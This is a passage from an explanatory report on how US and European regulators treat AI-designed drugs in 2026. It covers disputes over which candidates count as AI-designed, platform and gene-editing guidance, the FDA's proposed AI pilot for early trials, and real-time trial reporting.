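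Whether zasocitinib is AI-designed depends on the definition. pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO* calls it AI-designed, but its target was already well known, and its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulations as well as machine learning. Insilico wrote in its annual report that rentosertib would become the world's most advanced "AI-enabled" candidate on entering phase 3. Zasocitinib had already succeeded in phase 3 by then, so the claim holds only if "AI-enabled" is defined to exclude it.

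| Drug | What AI contributed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (lung fibrosis) | Ranked the target and generated the molecule | Phase 3 in China |
| Zasocitinib (psoriasis) | Helped select a molecule for a known target | Under FDA review |
| REC-4881 (inherited bowel polyps) | Helped find a new use for an existing molecule | Positive phase 1/2 results |

If an AI-designed drug is one whose molecule machine-learning models largely generated or selected, rentosertib qualifies and Recursion's REC-4881 does not. Zasocitinib is a borderline case, though whether it counts as AI-designed will not affect the FDA's decision. If the FDA approves it in March, many people will probably call it the first AI-designed drug on the market, and others could reasonably disagree.

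### Should AI-designed drugs get special treatment?

The case for judging the molecule alone is that the usual tests measure what matters to patients. Drug companies have always found molecules by methods that reviewers could not fully examine, including luck, mass screening and a chemist's intuition. Reviewers could still judge those molecules by the results of animal studies and trials. Rentosertib's history supports this view. Laboratory tests exposed the faults in the software's first designs, and ordinary safety monitoring detected the diarrhea and liver problems.

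One argument for a rule specific to AI is that AI may produce unfamiliar chemistry. Standard safety tests look mainly for known kinds of harm, so they might miss damage caused by a very unusual structure. This is a real concern, but the risk comes from novelty, and human chemists make novel molecules too. Design software also doesn't necessarily favor strange ones. Insilico selected its candidates partly because they were easy to make and had properties that medicinal chemists look for, and it aimed at a part of the enzyme that many kinase drugs target. Requiring more tests on unusual structures, whoever designed them, would address the problem more directly than a rule for AI.

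Companies may also keep poor records of how they chose a candidate. Insilico has published more than most, but its software has changed since, and another company might be unable to reconstruct why its program ranked one molecule above thousands of others. Such records are of little use for deciding whether a drug works, but they could help explain an unexpected side effect if, for example, the software had predicted that the molecule would also block another enzyme. They could also reveal gaps in the data behind the choice of target, such as too few patients from some populations. The EMA already asks companies to check discovery models for that kind of bias. Requiring companies to keep the main predictions about a candidate, and to disclose any that pointed to a danger, would cost them little. A varied group of trial participants would still be better protection against a drug that works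 only for some people.

The last argument is that the systems for evaluating new treatments may struggle to keep up with a growing flow of drug candidates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave this warning in a June 2026 essay, according to The Rundown AI. Insilico alone had nominated 31 candidates by July 2026, and 13 of them had been cleared for human trials. The company says it typically takes 12 to 18 months to nominate a candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for the traditional process.

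If AI produces many more candidate drugs, the FDA would probably see the increase first in investigational new drug applications (INDs). A company that designs ten times as many molecules cannot run ten times as many phase 3 trials, which are slow and expensive, but small first trials are much cheaper. Because an IND takes effect unless the FDA objects in time, overworked reviewers might miss a problem and let a trial go ahead rather than delay it. That risk supports hiring more reviewers or finding better ways to handle early trials, which the FDA's proposed AI pilot is partly about. It gives little support for a separate approval standard, since a reviewer with too many applications has the same difficulty whether people or software designed the molecules.

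A separate standard would also need a legal definition of "AI-designed", which would be hard to write, as zasocitinib shows. Companies now use the term freely because it attracts investors. If it brought extra requirements, many would say the same software had only assisted their chemists. Almost every new drug would qualify if the term brought faster review. Existing programs that speed up development avoid this problem because eligibility depends on the disease and the evidence. Insilico and Takeda have both used such programs without having to establish what their software contributed.

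## Approving families of related drugs under one plan

A changed drug molecule normally needs a new IND and new trials, but the FDA is starting to relax this requirement for treatments that share most of their parts. In gene editing, two patients with the same disease may need slightly different versions of one product. Under a draft from October 2026, a company could get a license for a range of versions and later add new ones based on laboratory data. This is the closest the agency has come to a change plan for the drug itself.

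### Staged approval of a single drug

Earlier reformers tried to make approval more flexible by collecting the evidence for a single drug over time. The 2012 report *Propelling Innovation in Drug Discovery, Development, and Evaluation*, by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, recommended that the FDA run pilot projects on adaptive approval under its existing powers. The council also wanted a route for approving a drug first for a narrow group of seriously ill patients. Congress created a version of that route in 2016, but only for drugs against bacteria and fungi.

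The EMA ran an adaptive pathways pilot from 2014 to 2016, in which companies proposed to widen or confirm early approvals using data from ordinary care. The agency received 62 applications and discussed 18 in detail. Six of those received joint advice from the EMA and the national bodies that decide whether a drug is worth paying for. The pilot created no new legal route. The EMA found that companies had trouble designing sound studies of patients in ordinary care.

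Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) objected in the *BMJ* that the approach would delay the burden of proof until after a drug went on sale, when companies often fail to finish the studies they have promised. The FDA's record with Accelerated Approval supports their objection.

Staged approval does nothing for a company with ten related drugs, which still has to develop each one separately.

### The platform designation

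Congress addressed that problem in December 2022, in the same spending law that gave device change plans their legal basis. The FDA can now designate a "platform technology", such as a delivery method or a virus that carries genes into cells. To qualify, the technology must meet several conditions:

- An approved drug already uses it.
- It is essential to that drug's structure or function.
- Other drugs that share structural elements can use it too.
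- Preliminary evidence indicates that reusing it would not harm quality, manufacturing or safety.
- Reusing it is reasonably likely to make development and review much more efficient.

The developer of a later drug can then rely on data from the earlier one, if it owns the data or has the owner's permission. It still has to show that the new drug is safe and effective.

A safety problem with a shared component can also affect other products that use it. In June 2025 the FDA granted the designation for AAVrh74, a viral vector that Sarepta Therapeutics used in several gene therapies for muscle diseases. The agency revoked it in July, after three patients who had received products based on the vector died of liver failure. It also halted Sarepta's trials of related products.

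### A drug made for one infant

KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver cannot properly clear ammonia from the blood. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. Doctors in Philadelphia and their collaborators took about six months to make a base editor, a molecule that changes a single letter of DNA, to correct one of KJ's mutations. Fatty particles called lipid nanoparticles carried the editor to the liver. The FDA allowed the treatment under an IND for one patient.

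KJ received the first dose in February 2025. Over the next seven weeks, the infant could eat more protein and doctors halved the dose of an ammonia-lowering medicine, according to *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (Musunuru, Grandinette and colleagues, 2025). The doctors saw no serious side effects. They judged a liver biopsy too risky, so they could not directly measure how many cells the editor had corrected.

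The editor does not work for a child with a different CPS1 mutation, although most of the product could stay the same. The Scientist reported that the companies that made such treatments did so at their own risk, which is hard to repeat for every mutation.

### The plausible mechanism draft

The FDA's leaders outlined a response in a medical journal in November 2025. Critics complained that it lacked detail, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments*, and the agency followed it on 23 February 2026 with a draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). The framework has five elements:

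1. The sponsor identifies a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality that clearly causes the disease.
2. The therapy acts on that abnormality or on its immediate biological effects.
3. Doctors know how the disease develops without treatment.
4. The sponsor confirms that the therapy reached and changed its target.
5. Patients improve.

The draft is meant for cases with too few patients for a randomized trial, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). It focuses on genome editing and RNA-based therapies, but the FDA notes that the general concepts may apply to other individualized treatments. Sponsors must still meet the existing legal standard of substantial evidence of effectiveness, and the draft describes how they might do so with data from a handful of patients.

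The third element matters most when there is no comparison group. Suppose four infants receive a new treatment and all four survive. If only one in ten untreated infants survives, this would happen by luck once in 10,000 times. If half of untreated infants survive, it would happen by luck about 6 percent of the time. Survival alone would therefore be weak evidence for a treatment like KJ's, and the sponsor would need other measures, such as ammonia levels and how much protein the child can tolerate. These calculations assume that the treated infants were no healthier than the untreated ones, which is difficult to check with four patients.

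The draft also allows a developer to reuse one editing technology with a different guide RNA, the short sequence that directs the editor to a particular place in the DNA. The Scientist reported that the FDA's expectations for manufacturing such products were less clear. Ropes & Gray (2026) also found that the draft left significant questions open for companies and investors.

### Reusing evidence from earlier products

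Two more drafts deal with parts of the problem. In April 2026 the FDA proposed standard methods for assessing the safety of genome editing. A draft from June covers "prior knowledge", meaning published findings and a company's experience with its own platform. If two products use the same lipid nanoparticle, data on its safety and on where it travels in the body may support both, as ArentFox Schiff's *Gene Editing for Human Therapies Just Got a Shortcut* explains. The sponsor must give the FDA a scientific reason why the old data apply to the new product.

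A sponsor can also cite another company's confidential filing with that company's permission. According to the law firm AGG, this becomes harder at the licensing stage, where the FDA expects the applicant to submit manufacturing information directly and to control the process itself. A small developer could therefore cite a supplier's nanoparticle data to begin a trial but need much more information from the supplier to get a license.

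Companies want the June draft to cover other cell and gene therapies explicitly, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to expand prior knowledge guidance*.

### One license for many gene editors

The October draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), goes further by changing what counts as a separate product. It covers diseases caused by known mutations in a single gene, where every version of the treatment is meant to produce the same editing outcome. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*, a company could develop several versions under one IND and then include them in one license application. During the agency's webinar, Andrew Byrnes, who heads one of its gene therapy divisions, called separate development of every version "infeasible" and "not necessary".

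The company defines an "individualized feature space", a set of limits on how far the versions may differ. It might allow different guide RNAs, editor proteins or particular combinations of the two. The delivery vehicle, formulation, cell type and strength stay fixed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026). The FDA would treat a new version within these limits as a manufacturing change. The company would submit it as a supplement to its license, normally without another clinical trial.

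MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* describes what happens to changes of different sizes. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Change after approval | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A new guide RNA within the agreed limits | A supplement with laboratory data |
| A guide RNA or editor outside the limits | A prior approval supplement to widen the limits |
| A different delivery particle | Possibly a new license application, if it fundamentally alters the product or adds significant risk |
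| An editor for a different gene and disease | A separate application |

Each new version has to pass laboratory tests of activity and safety. A new guide may resemble a stretch of DNA that the previous guide did not, and direct the editor to the wrong place. Data on the shared nanoparticle cannot rule this out, so the safety tests cover every combination of guide and editor.

The activity tests are useful only if laboratory results predict how patients respond. Suppose a company has treated patients with three versions, which correct 40, 50 and 60 percent of liver cells in a dish, and patients on all three improve. A fourth version that corrects 52 percent falls within the range the company has studied. A fifth that corrects 25 percent might still help, but the trial provides no evidence of that. The FDA therefore expects the versions tested in patients to represent the full range that the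 company wants to license. Even then, results in a dish may not predict what happens in a liver, and MichBio notes that the draft does not automatically settle this. With only a few patients on each version, the company may also struggle to show where the effect starts to fail.

The feature space resembles a device maker's PCCP, but a gene-editing company must submit a supplement for each new version. The draft also recommends a post-approval change management protocol, the international name for a comparability protocol. The FDA is in effect extending its manufacturing rules to changes in the active part of the drug.

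Some developers have programs that would fit. Beam Therapeutics has chosen three base editors for different mutations that cause phenylketonuria, a disorder in which the body cannot break down part of the protein in food. It expects to begin dosing in early 2027, in a trial designed to add editors for other mutations. Beam estimates that once a platform is licensed, a new version will need about 10 percent of a full development package, according to Nexithon Technologies. Beam has a commercial interest in that forecast, and no company has yet taken a new version through this process. Prime Medicine treated its first patient with an editor for one mutation that causes Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, on 5 October 2026. An editor for other mutations in the same gene could reuse most of its components.

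### What is in force

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Platform technology designation (2022) | Law |
| Plausible mechanism framework (February 2026) | Draft |
| Safety testing of genome editing (April 2026) | Draft |
| Use of prior knowledge (June 2026) | Draft |
| Individualized genome editing (October 2026) | Draft; comments closed on 27 November |

The FDA does not appear to have finalized any of the four drafts. The October draft does not require a platform designation, and having one does not create a feature space.

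The 2022 platform law does not mention AI. The FDA's public summaries of the plausible mechanism and October drafts do not mention it either, so AI design is at most a side issue in those drafts.

### Could one AI system define a family?

An AI company might want similar treatment for all the molecules that one design system produces. Neither the FDA nor any company appears to have proposed this, so any judgment about whether it could work rests on analogy.

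The analogy between design software and a shared nanoparticle is weak for ordinary pills. Two gene editors that use the same nanoparticle both deliver it into the patient, so if it inflames the liver in one trial, doctors have reason to expect the same in the next. Design software never enters the body, and two molecules from Insilico's Chemistry42 may have different structures, bind different proteins and break down into different substances. Insilico could argue that the software was essential to a molecule's structure, but the platform law also requires the drugs to share structural elements, and using the same software does not give them any.

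A design system could still build a track record. Suppose 20 of its molecules have gone through animal tests and none has damaged the liver. Even if the next molecule were a random draw from the same source, the true rate of liver damage could be as high as about 14 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit). Such a record might help a company decide what to develop, but it's a poor reason to skip a liver test. The next molecule is also unlikely to be a random draw, because the company may have retrained the system or used it for a new kind of target. The FDA would then need to know which version produced which molecules, and whether the old results applied to the new version.

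The case for a single plan is stronger when AI works inside a family of drugs that share physical parts. If a model picks the guide RNA for each new mutation, the October draft's tests would apply to the result however it was chosen, and the company could retrain the model freely. If the company used a model's prediction to replace a laboratory search for unintended edits, the FDA's 2025 draft on AI evidence would presumably apply, and each retraining would matter.

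Personalized cancer vaccines are an exception, because a shared algorithm does let evidence from one product support another. In intismeran autogene, an experimental vaccine from Moderna and Merck, an algorithm selects up to 34 mutations from each patient's tumor, so almost every trial participant receives a different product. The trial therefore tests the selection method together with the shared RNA and nanoparticle. Its results can support a vaccine that nobody has received before, but only while the algorithm stays the same. If the company retrained it to choose different mutations, regulators would have to decide how much of the trial still applied. A plan agreed in advance, with limits on retraining and tests for each new version, would make sense for such a product. The October draft would not provide one, because it covers only gene editing for inherited single-gene diseases.

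## The 2026 proposal for an AI pilot in early trials

On 29 April 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should run a pilot program for AI in early drug trials. The agency wants to learn whether AI can help companies choose doses, notice side effects and decide sooner whether a drug deserves a larger trial. The proposal is about how companies run trials, regardless of whether AI or a chemist designed the drug. As of early December, the FDA does not appear to have published a final design or chosen any participants.

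### What the notice proposed

The proposal appeared in FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026). The notice calls early trials a "critical bottleneck" because they have few patients, uncertain doses and slow decisions about whether to continue. It lists these possible uses of AI:

- recruiting patients, and selecting or grouping them by biomarkers
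- guiding dose escalation, in which small groups of participants receive rising doses
- monitoring safety
- supporting adaptive trial designs
- helping to decide earlier whether a drug should move from phase 1 to phase 2
- assessing biomarkers and validating endpoints

The last item looks ambitious for an early trial. Sysnav had data from 125 patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy and still struggled to show what a change in stride velocity meant to them.

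The pilot would be open to companies running or planning early trials of products handled by CDER, CBER or the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence. The notice doesn't define "early phase", but it mentions first-in-human trials and the step from phase 1 to phase 2. One of the two real-time trials the FDA announced alongside it is a phase 2 trial, so some phase 2 work would presumably qualify. The FDA asked what its selection criteria should be and how to include companies of different sizes.

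Companies' AI systems would have to fit the principles of a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including safety, privacy and fairness. The FDA would also apply the approach in its 2025 draft on AI evidence. In the notice, the FDA does not promise participants faster review or waive any requirements.

### How the FDA might judge success

Much of the notice consists of questions about measurement.

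| Subject | Measures the FDA asks about |
|---|---|
| Speed | Time to start, enroll and complete a trial, and time from the end of phase 1 to the start of phase 2 |
| Decisions | Quality and timeliness, agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions, and fewer failures in late trials |
| Safety and data | Time to detect and respond to a safety signal, rates of side effects, and completeness and accuracy of data |
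| The AI system | Accuracy, stability over time (including model drift), and performance across patient groups and trial sites |
| Trust | Explainability, privacy, fairness, and the views of investigators, participants and regulators |

The FDA also asked what to compare the results with, suggesting past trials, simultaneous trials without AI, or simulations.

Some of these measures could mislead. Suppose a committee makes 100 decisions about whether to raise a dose, raising it 90 times and stopping 10 times. A model that always recommends a higher dose would agree with the committee 90 percent of the time, yet it would miss every dose that the committee thought too dangerous. Weighted kappa, the statistic in PathAI's study, would give this model a score of zero. But even a good agreement score has limited meaning, because a model that improves on the committee's judgment must sometimes disagree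 with it.

Drift is hard to detect in a small trial. A model that is normally right for 90 percent of patients should be right for about 27 of the next 30. If its true accuracy falls to 80 percent, the expected number falls only to 24, and an unchanged model would get 24 or fewer right about 7 percent of the time by chance. The FDA could pool results from several trials, but only if the trials used the same model for similar patients.

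The notice also leaves open whether a company could retrain its model partway through a trial.

### Two trials that report in real time

A day before the notice appeared, the FDA announced two "proof-of-concept" trials in which it receives selected results in real time (*Agency unveils real-time trial proofs-of-concept and upcoming pilot program*). AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in patients with previously untreated mantle cell lymphoma. Its sites include MD Anderson Cancer Center and the University of Pennsylvania. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase 1b trial in limited-stage small cell lung cancer, and Amgen was still choosing sites in April.

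In an ordinary trial, hospital staff copy data from patients' records into a separate system and send them to the sponsor, which combines and analyzes them before submitting results to the FDA. Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania says in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* that in the new arrangement, "as soon as data is entered into the source documentation it can be transmitted". The technology company Paradigm Health runs the system that carries the signals. By the time of the announcement, the FDA had received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial but not from Amgen's.

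The FDA and each sponsor agree in advance on what the agency will see. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*, reports that Marty Makary, then commissioner, gave as examples a patient developing a fever or going into the hospital, and a radiologist reporting that a tumor has shrunk. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, wanted to go further and asked whether the agency could decide with less data: "Can we make a decision based on signal information?"

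It isn't clear how much of this requires AI. A simple rule can send an alert when a patient's temperature passes 38 degrees. AI would be more useful for finding side effects in doctors' free-text notes, but someone would have to check how many it missed. In its announcement, the FDA credits "AI and data science" with making real-time trials possible but doesn't explain what the AI does.

### How much time could real-time reporting save?

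Makary told reporters that an average of 45 percent of the time from phase 1 to filing an application is "dead time", mostly spent on paperwork and similar chores. Walsh saw a chance to cut overall trial time by "20, 30, 40%". Both figures come from Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026).

The upper end of Walsh's range looks implausible for real-time reporting alone. If it takes eight years to get from phase 1 to an application, and 3.6 of those years are dead time, a 40 percent saving would be 3.2 years, or almost nine-tenths of the dead time. Faster reporting also wouldn't shorten some common delays, such as ethics review and contract negotiations. These can add up to 13 months before a US trial enrolls its first patient, according to *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department.

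The FDA has a better argument about the gaps between phases. Sponsors usually run each phase as a separate study, then pause to analyze the results and plan the next one. The agency says that if reviewers followed the results all along, the pause could shrink or disappear, and trials could become "continuous". This could save months if the sponsor also had the next protocol, the money and enough of the drug ready.

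The AstraZeneca trial has so far shown that signals can reach the FDA, but not that trials finish sooner. Meagher said it was "still too early to say" whether the system would make trials more efficient, since sites and sponsors first have to set it up and train their staff. In November, Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that the effect on development times was still undemonstrated.

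### The risks of watching a trial as it runs

Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), who advise companies on dealing with the FDA, raise several objections in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*. One is that looking at results repeatedly can produce false conclusions. The table shows the chance that a drug with no effect will produce at least one "significant" result if someone tests the accumulating data at evenly spaced intervals, using the usual 5 percent threshold.

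| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The standard statistical remedy is to plan the looks at the data in advance and set a stricter significance threshold for each. With ten looks, a threshold of about 1 percent keeps the overall risk of a false positive near 5 percent. But Tobolowsky and Valentine note that FDA reviewers often run their own unplanned analyses of finished trials, and ask what would stop reviewers from doing the same during a trial.

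They also ask how the FDA could discuss a signal with a sponsor that is not supposed to know the results yet. Many trials already have an independent board that reviews the data in confidence and can recommend stopping the trial. If the FDA watches the same data, the two may reach different conclusions. The sponsor, which is legally responsible for the trial, might also know less about it than the FDA does.

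Early data can also be wrong. A hospital may enter a tumor measurement incorrectly or miss another illness that explains a fever, and sponsors normally find such errors when they clean the data. According to Schell, Sarah Moeller, a consultant on inspections, pointed out that fast reporting does not ensure data integrity or proper patient consent.

These objections are weaker for safety signals in small cancer trials, where doctors and patients often know who is receiving the drug and nobody wants to wait months to learn of a dangerous reaction. The benefit is also smaller there, because sponsors must already report serious, unexpected suspected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, or seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. The objections are much stronger for the main outcome of a large blinded trial, and the FDA will eventually have to answer them because its stated goal is to run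 real-time trials in all phases.

### Did the FDA choose ten companies with AI-designed drugs?

The FDA's documents do not show that the agency has launched an "Accelerated AI Pathway Pilot" or chosen ten companies whose AI-designed drugs will get a faster route into phase 1. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Accelerated AI Pathway Pilot*, an article on a vendor's website, reports that the agency has already done both.

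| Claim | What the FDA's documents show |
|---|---|
| The FDA launched an "Accelerated AI Pathway Pilot" | The notice has a different title and describes a "proposed pilot program" |
| Companies had 30 days to apply | The public had 30 days to comment |
| The FDA selected ten companies | The FDA planned to select participants in August and gave no number |
| The pilot is for AI-designed drugs | The pilot is for AI that helps run early trials |
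| An interactive review replaces the fixed 30-day period for an IND | The notice does not mention changing that period |

The FDA still called the pilot "proposed" in late May, when FDA (2026) extended the comment period to 29 June.

The article's details also contradict the claim. It says that the FDA published no names and calls its list of companies "representative examples" that "one can infer" from public information. It describes the selection as complete but also says that the FDA was to announce participants in August. Several of the listed companies have only preclinical candidates, while zasocitinib had reached phase 3. Another entry is AbCellera's COVID-19 antibody, which the article labels an "earlier example". A company would not need a special route into phase 1 for a drug already in or past that phase. The article also cites no FDA document for the number ten.

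The public record shows only that two large drug companies, AstraZeneca and Amgen, are running real-time trials and that the FDA has proposed a wider pilot. For investors, a company's presence on the list of ten is not a sign of FDA support.

### What commenters wanted

Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that almost 240 organizations and individuals responded. Many of the commenters he describes asked what the pilot is for.

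BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, could not tell whether the FDA mainly wanted to promote real-time reporting or AI. It suggested discussing AI separately with companies, patient groups and academic researchers, since AI has many more uses in trials than the pilot would cover. The confusion is understandable, because the FDA titled its 15 May information session "Real-Time Clinical Trials RFI", although the words "real-time" never appear in the notice.

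BIO also asked what "real-time" data would mean. The FDA might receive raw hospital records, uncleaned trial data, or data that the sponsor had checked and released. BIO asked the agency to keep to an earlier statement that it did not expect to require data on individual patients. BIO also asked whether a model's dosing recommendation would require a formal change to the trial protocol, and whether companies should tell participants about the AI in consent forms. Requiring an amendment for every recommendation could mean the model saves little time, but requiring none could allow a model to change what volunteers receive without anyone outside the company reviewing it.

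PhRMA, the trade group for large drug companies, wanted the pilot to cover several disease areas and prioritize common uses of AI, so that the lessons would apply widely. It asked the FDA to protect trade secrets and to confirm that joining would not delay or replace a company's regular meetings with the agency. It also asked the FDA to hold its own AI tools to the standards it sets for industry, with a credibility assessment, controls on changes and human review before a tool's output influences a decision. That request is fair because, if the FDA used a model to decide which signals reviewers should examine, an unannounced update to it could matter as much as an update to the sponsor's model.

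The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which regulatory gap the pilot was meant to close. The FDA had suggested that companies could adapt projects already under way, and the institute wanted guidance on which parts of those projects would fit. It also doubted that the FDA's proposed three to six months would be enough. That doubt is well founded, because a pilot that short could measure how quickly sites enroll patients but could not show whether better early decisions reduce phase 3 failures, which is one of the measures in the notice.

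FasterCures, a health program of the Milken Institute, also wrote to the FDA, citing its work building research networks for community health. A pilot limited to leading cancer centers would provide little evidence of whether the tools work in community hospitals, which may have older record systems and fewer research staff than MD Anderson.

Paradigm Health (2026) filed a response that it says draws on input from drug companies and healthcare providers. The company calls itself the only technology provider implementing the FDA's real-time trials, so it has a commercial interest in a larger program.

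### The departures of Makary and Walsh

The FDA had planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August. Neither step appears to have happened by early December. Schell's November survey of federal trial initiatives mentions only the April announcements in its entry on real-time trials.

Makary and Walsh, the project's two most visible supporters, had left the agency by 5 June, while the comment period was still open. Schell wrote at the time that no new champion had emerged. Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, also left. Tala Fakhouri, the former FDA AI official, told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who now led AI efforts across the agency, and that the FDA officials speaking about AI at conferences all represented individual divisions.

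The departures probably hurt the pilot more than they hurt the 2025 draft guidance, which belongs largely to the drug center. The notice assigned the pilot to the deputy chief medical officer in the commissioner's office, so the pilot depended more on the commissioner's interest. Still, no public document shows that the departures caused the delay. The FDA had extended the comment period by a month and then had almost 240 responses to read, many of which questioned the basic design. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner after Makary, said that AI remained a top priority.

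Diamantas told Congress that former officials' journal articles are not agency guidance. According to The FDA Group, that statement also covered the article on the plausible mechanism pathway by Makary and Vinay Prasad, the former head of CBER. Companies can instead consult the February draft guidance on that subject.

Tobolowsky and Valentine report that Walsh said at a press event that real-time data might eventually make some formal meetings with the FDA unnecessary. No guidance says so, and a company that skipped a meeting for that reason would be taking a serious risk. Tobolowsky and Valentine argue that meetings often resolve problems that data alone would not.

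### Operation TrialBlazer and other plans

The department's main plan for faster trials is Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS announced on 22 June 2026. Its AI component is outside the FDA's part of the plan. The National Institutes of Health plans to use AI tools to help run trials in rural and other underserved areas. ARPA-H, the department's agency for high-risk research, is funding models that predict a drug's safety and help choose doses before human trials. The FDA's chapter mentions neither the proposed AI pilot nor real-time trials. Its closest provision is support for alternatives to animal tests, which can include computer models.

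Instead, the FDA's chapter introduced a different program, the Expedited IND Pilot, whose name is easy to confuse with the supposed "Accelerated AI Pathway Pilot". FDA (2026) announced its final design on 15 September and accepted applications until 30 October. The program pairs drug companies with research institutions that help them prepare an IND. The FDA reviews parts of the application as they become ready, before the formal 30-day review begins, hoping to find problems early enough to avoid putting the trial on hold.

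This pilot addresses a delay that real-time reporting cannot reduce. According to the TrialBlazer plan, an average of 380 days pass between a company's request for a meeting about a planned IND and the filing of that IND. The pilot might benefit any company, including one with an AI-designed molecule. In November, Diamantas publicly promoted the strong interest in the program, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

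ARPA-H has also taken up the idea of real-time trials. On 30 September it launched SURPASS, a program that will fund teams for five years to test automation, analysis of data during a trial, and trials without separate phases, according to *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026). Each team must include a drug sponsor and will probably include a company that can predict a drug's effects by computer. A related project will use AI to help hospitals that have never run trials get ready for them.

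Daria Fedyukina, who manages SURPASS, thought the program could aim to cut the cost of clinical development tenfold and the time it takes by at least half, though it had not yet chosen its teams. She said that the FDA had taken part in the planning and that there would be no surprises for regulators, but the FDA has not committed to accepting results from such trials as evidence for approval.
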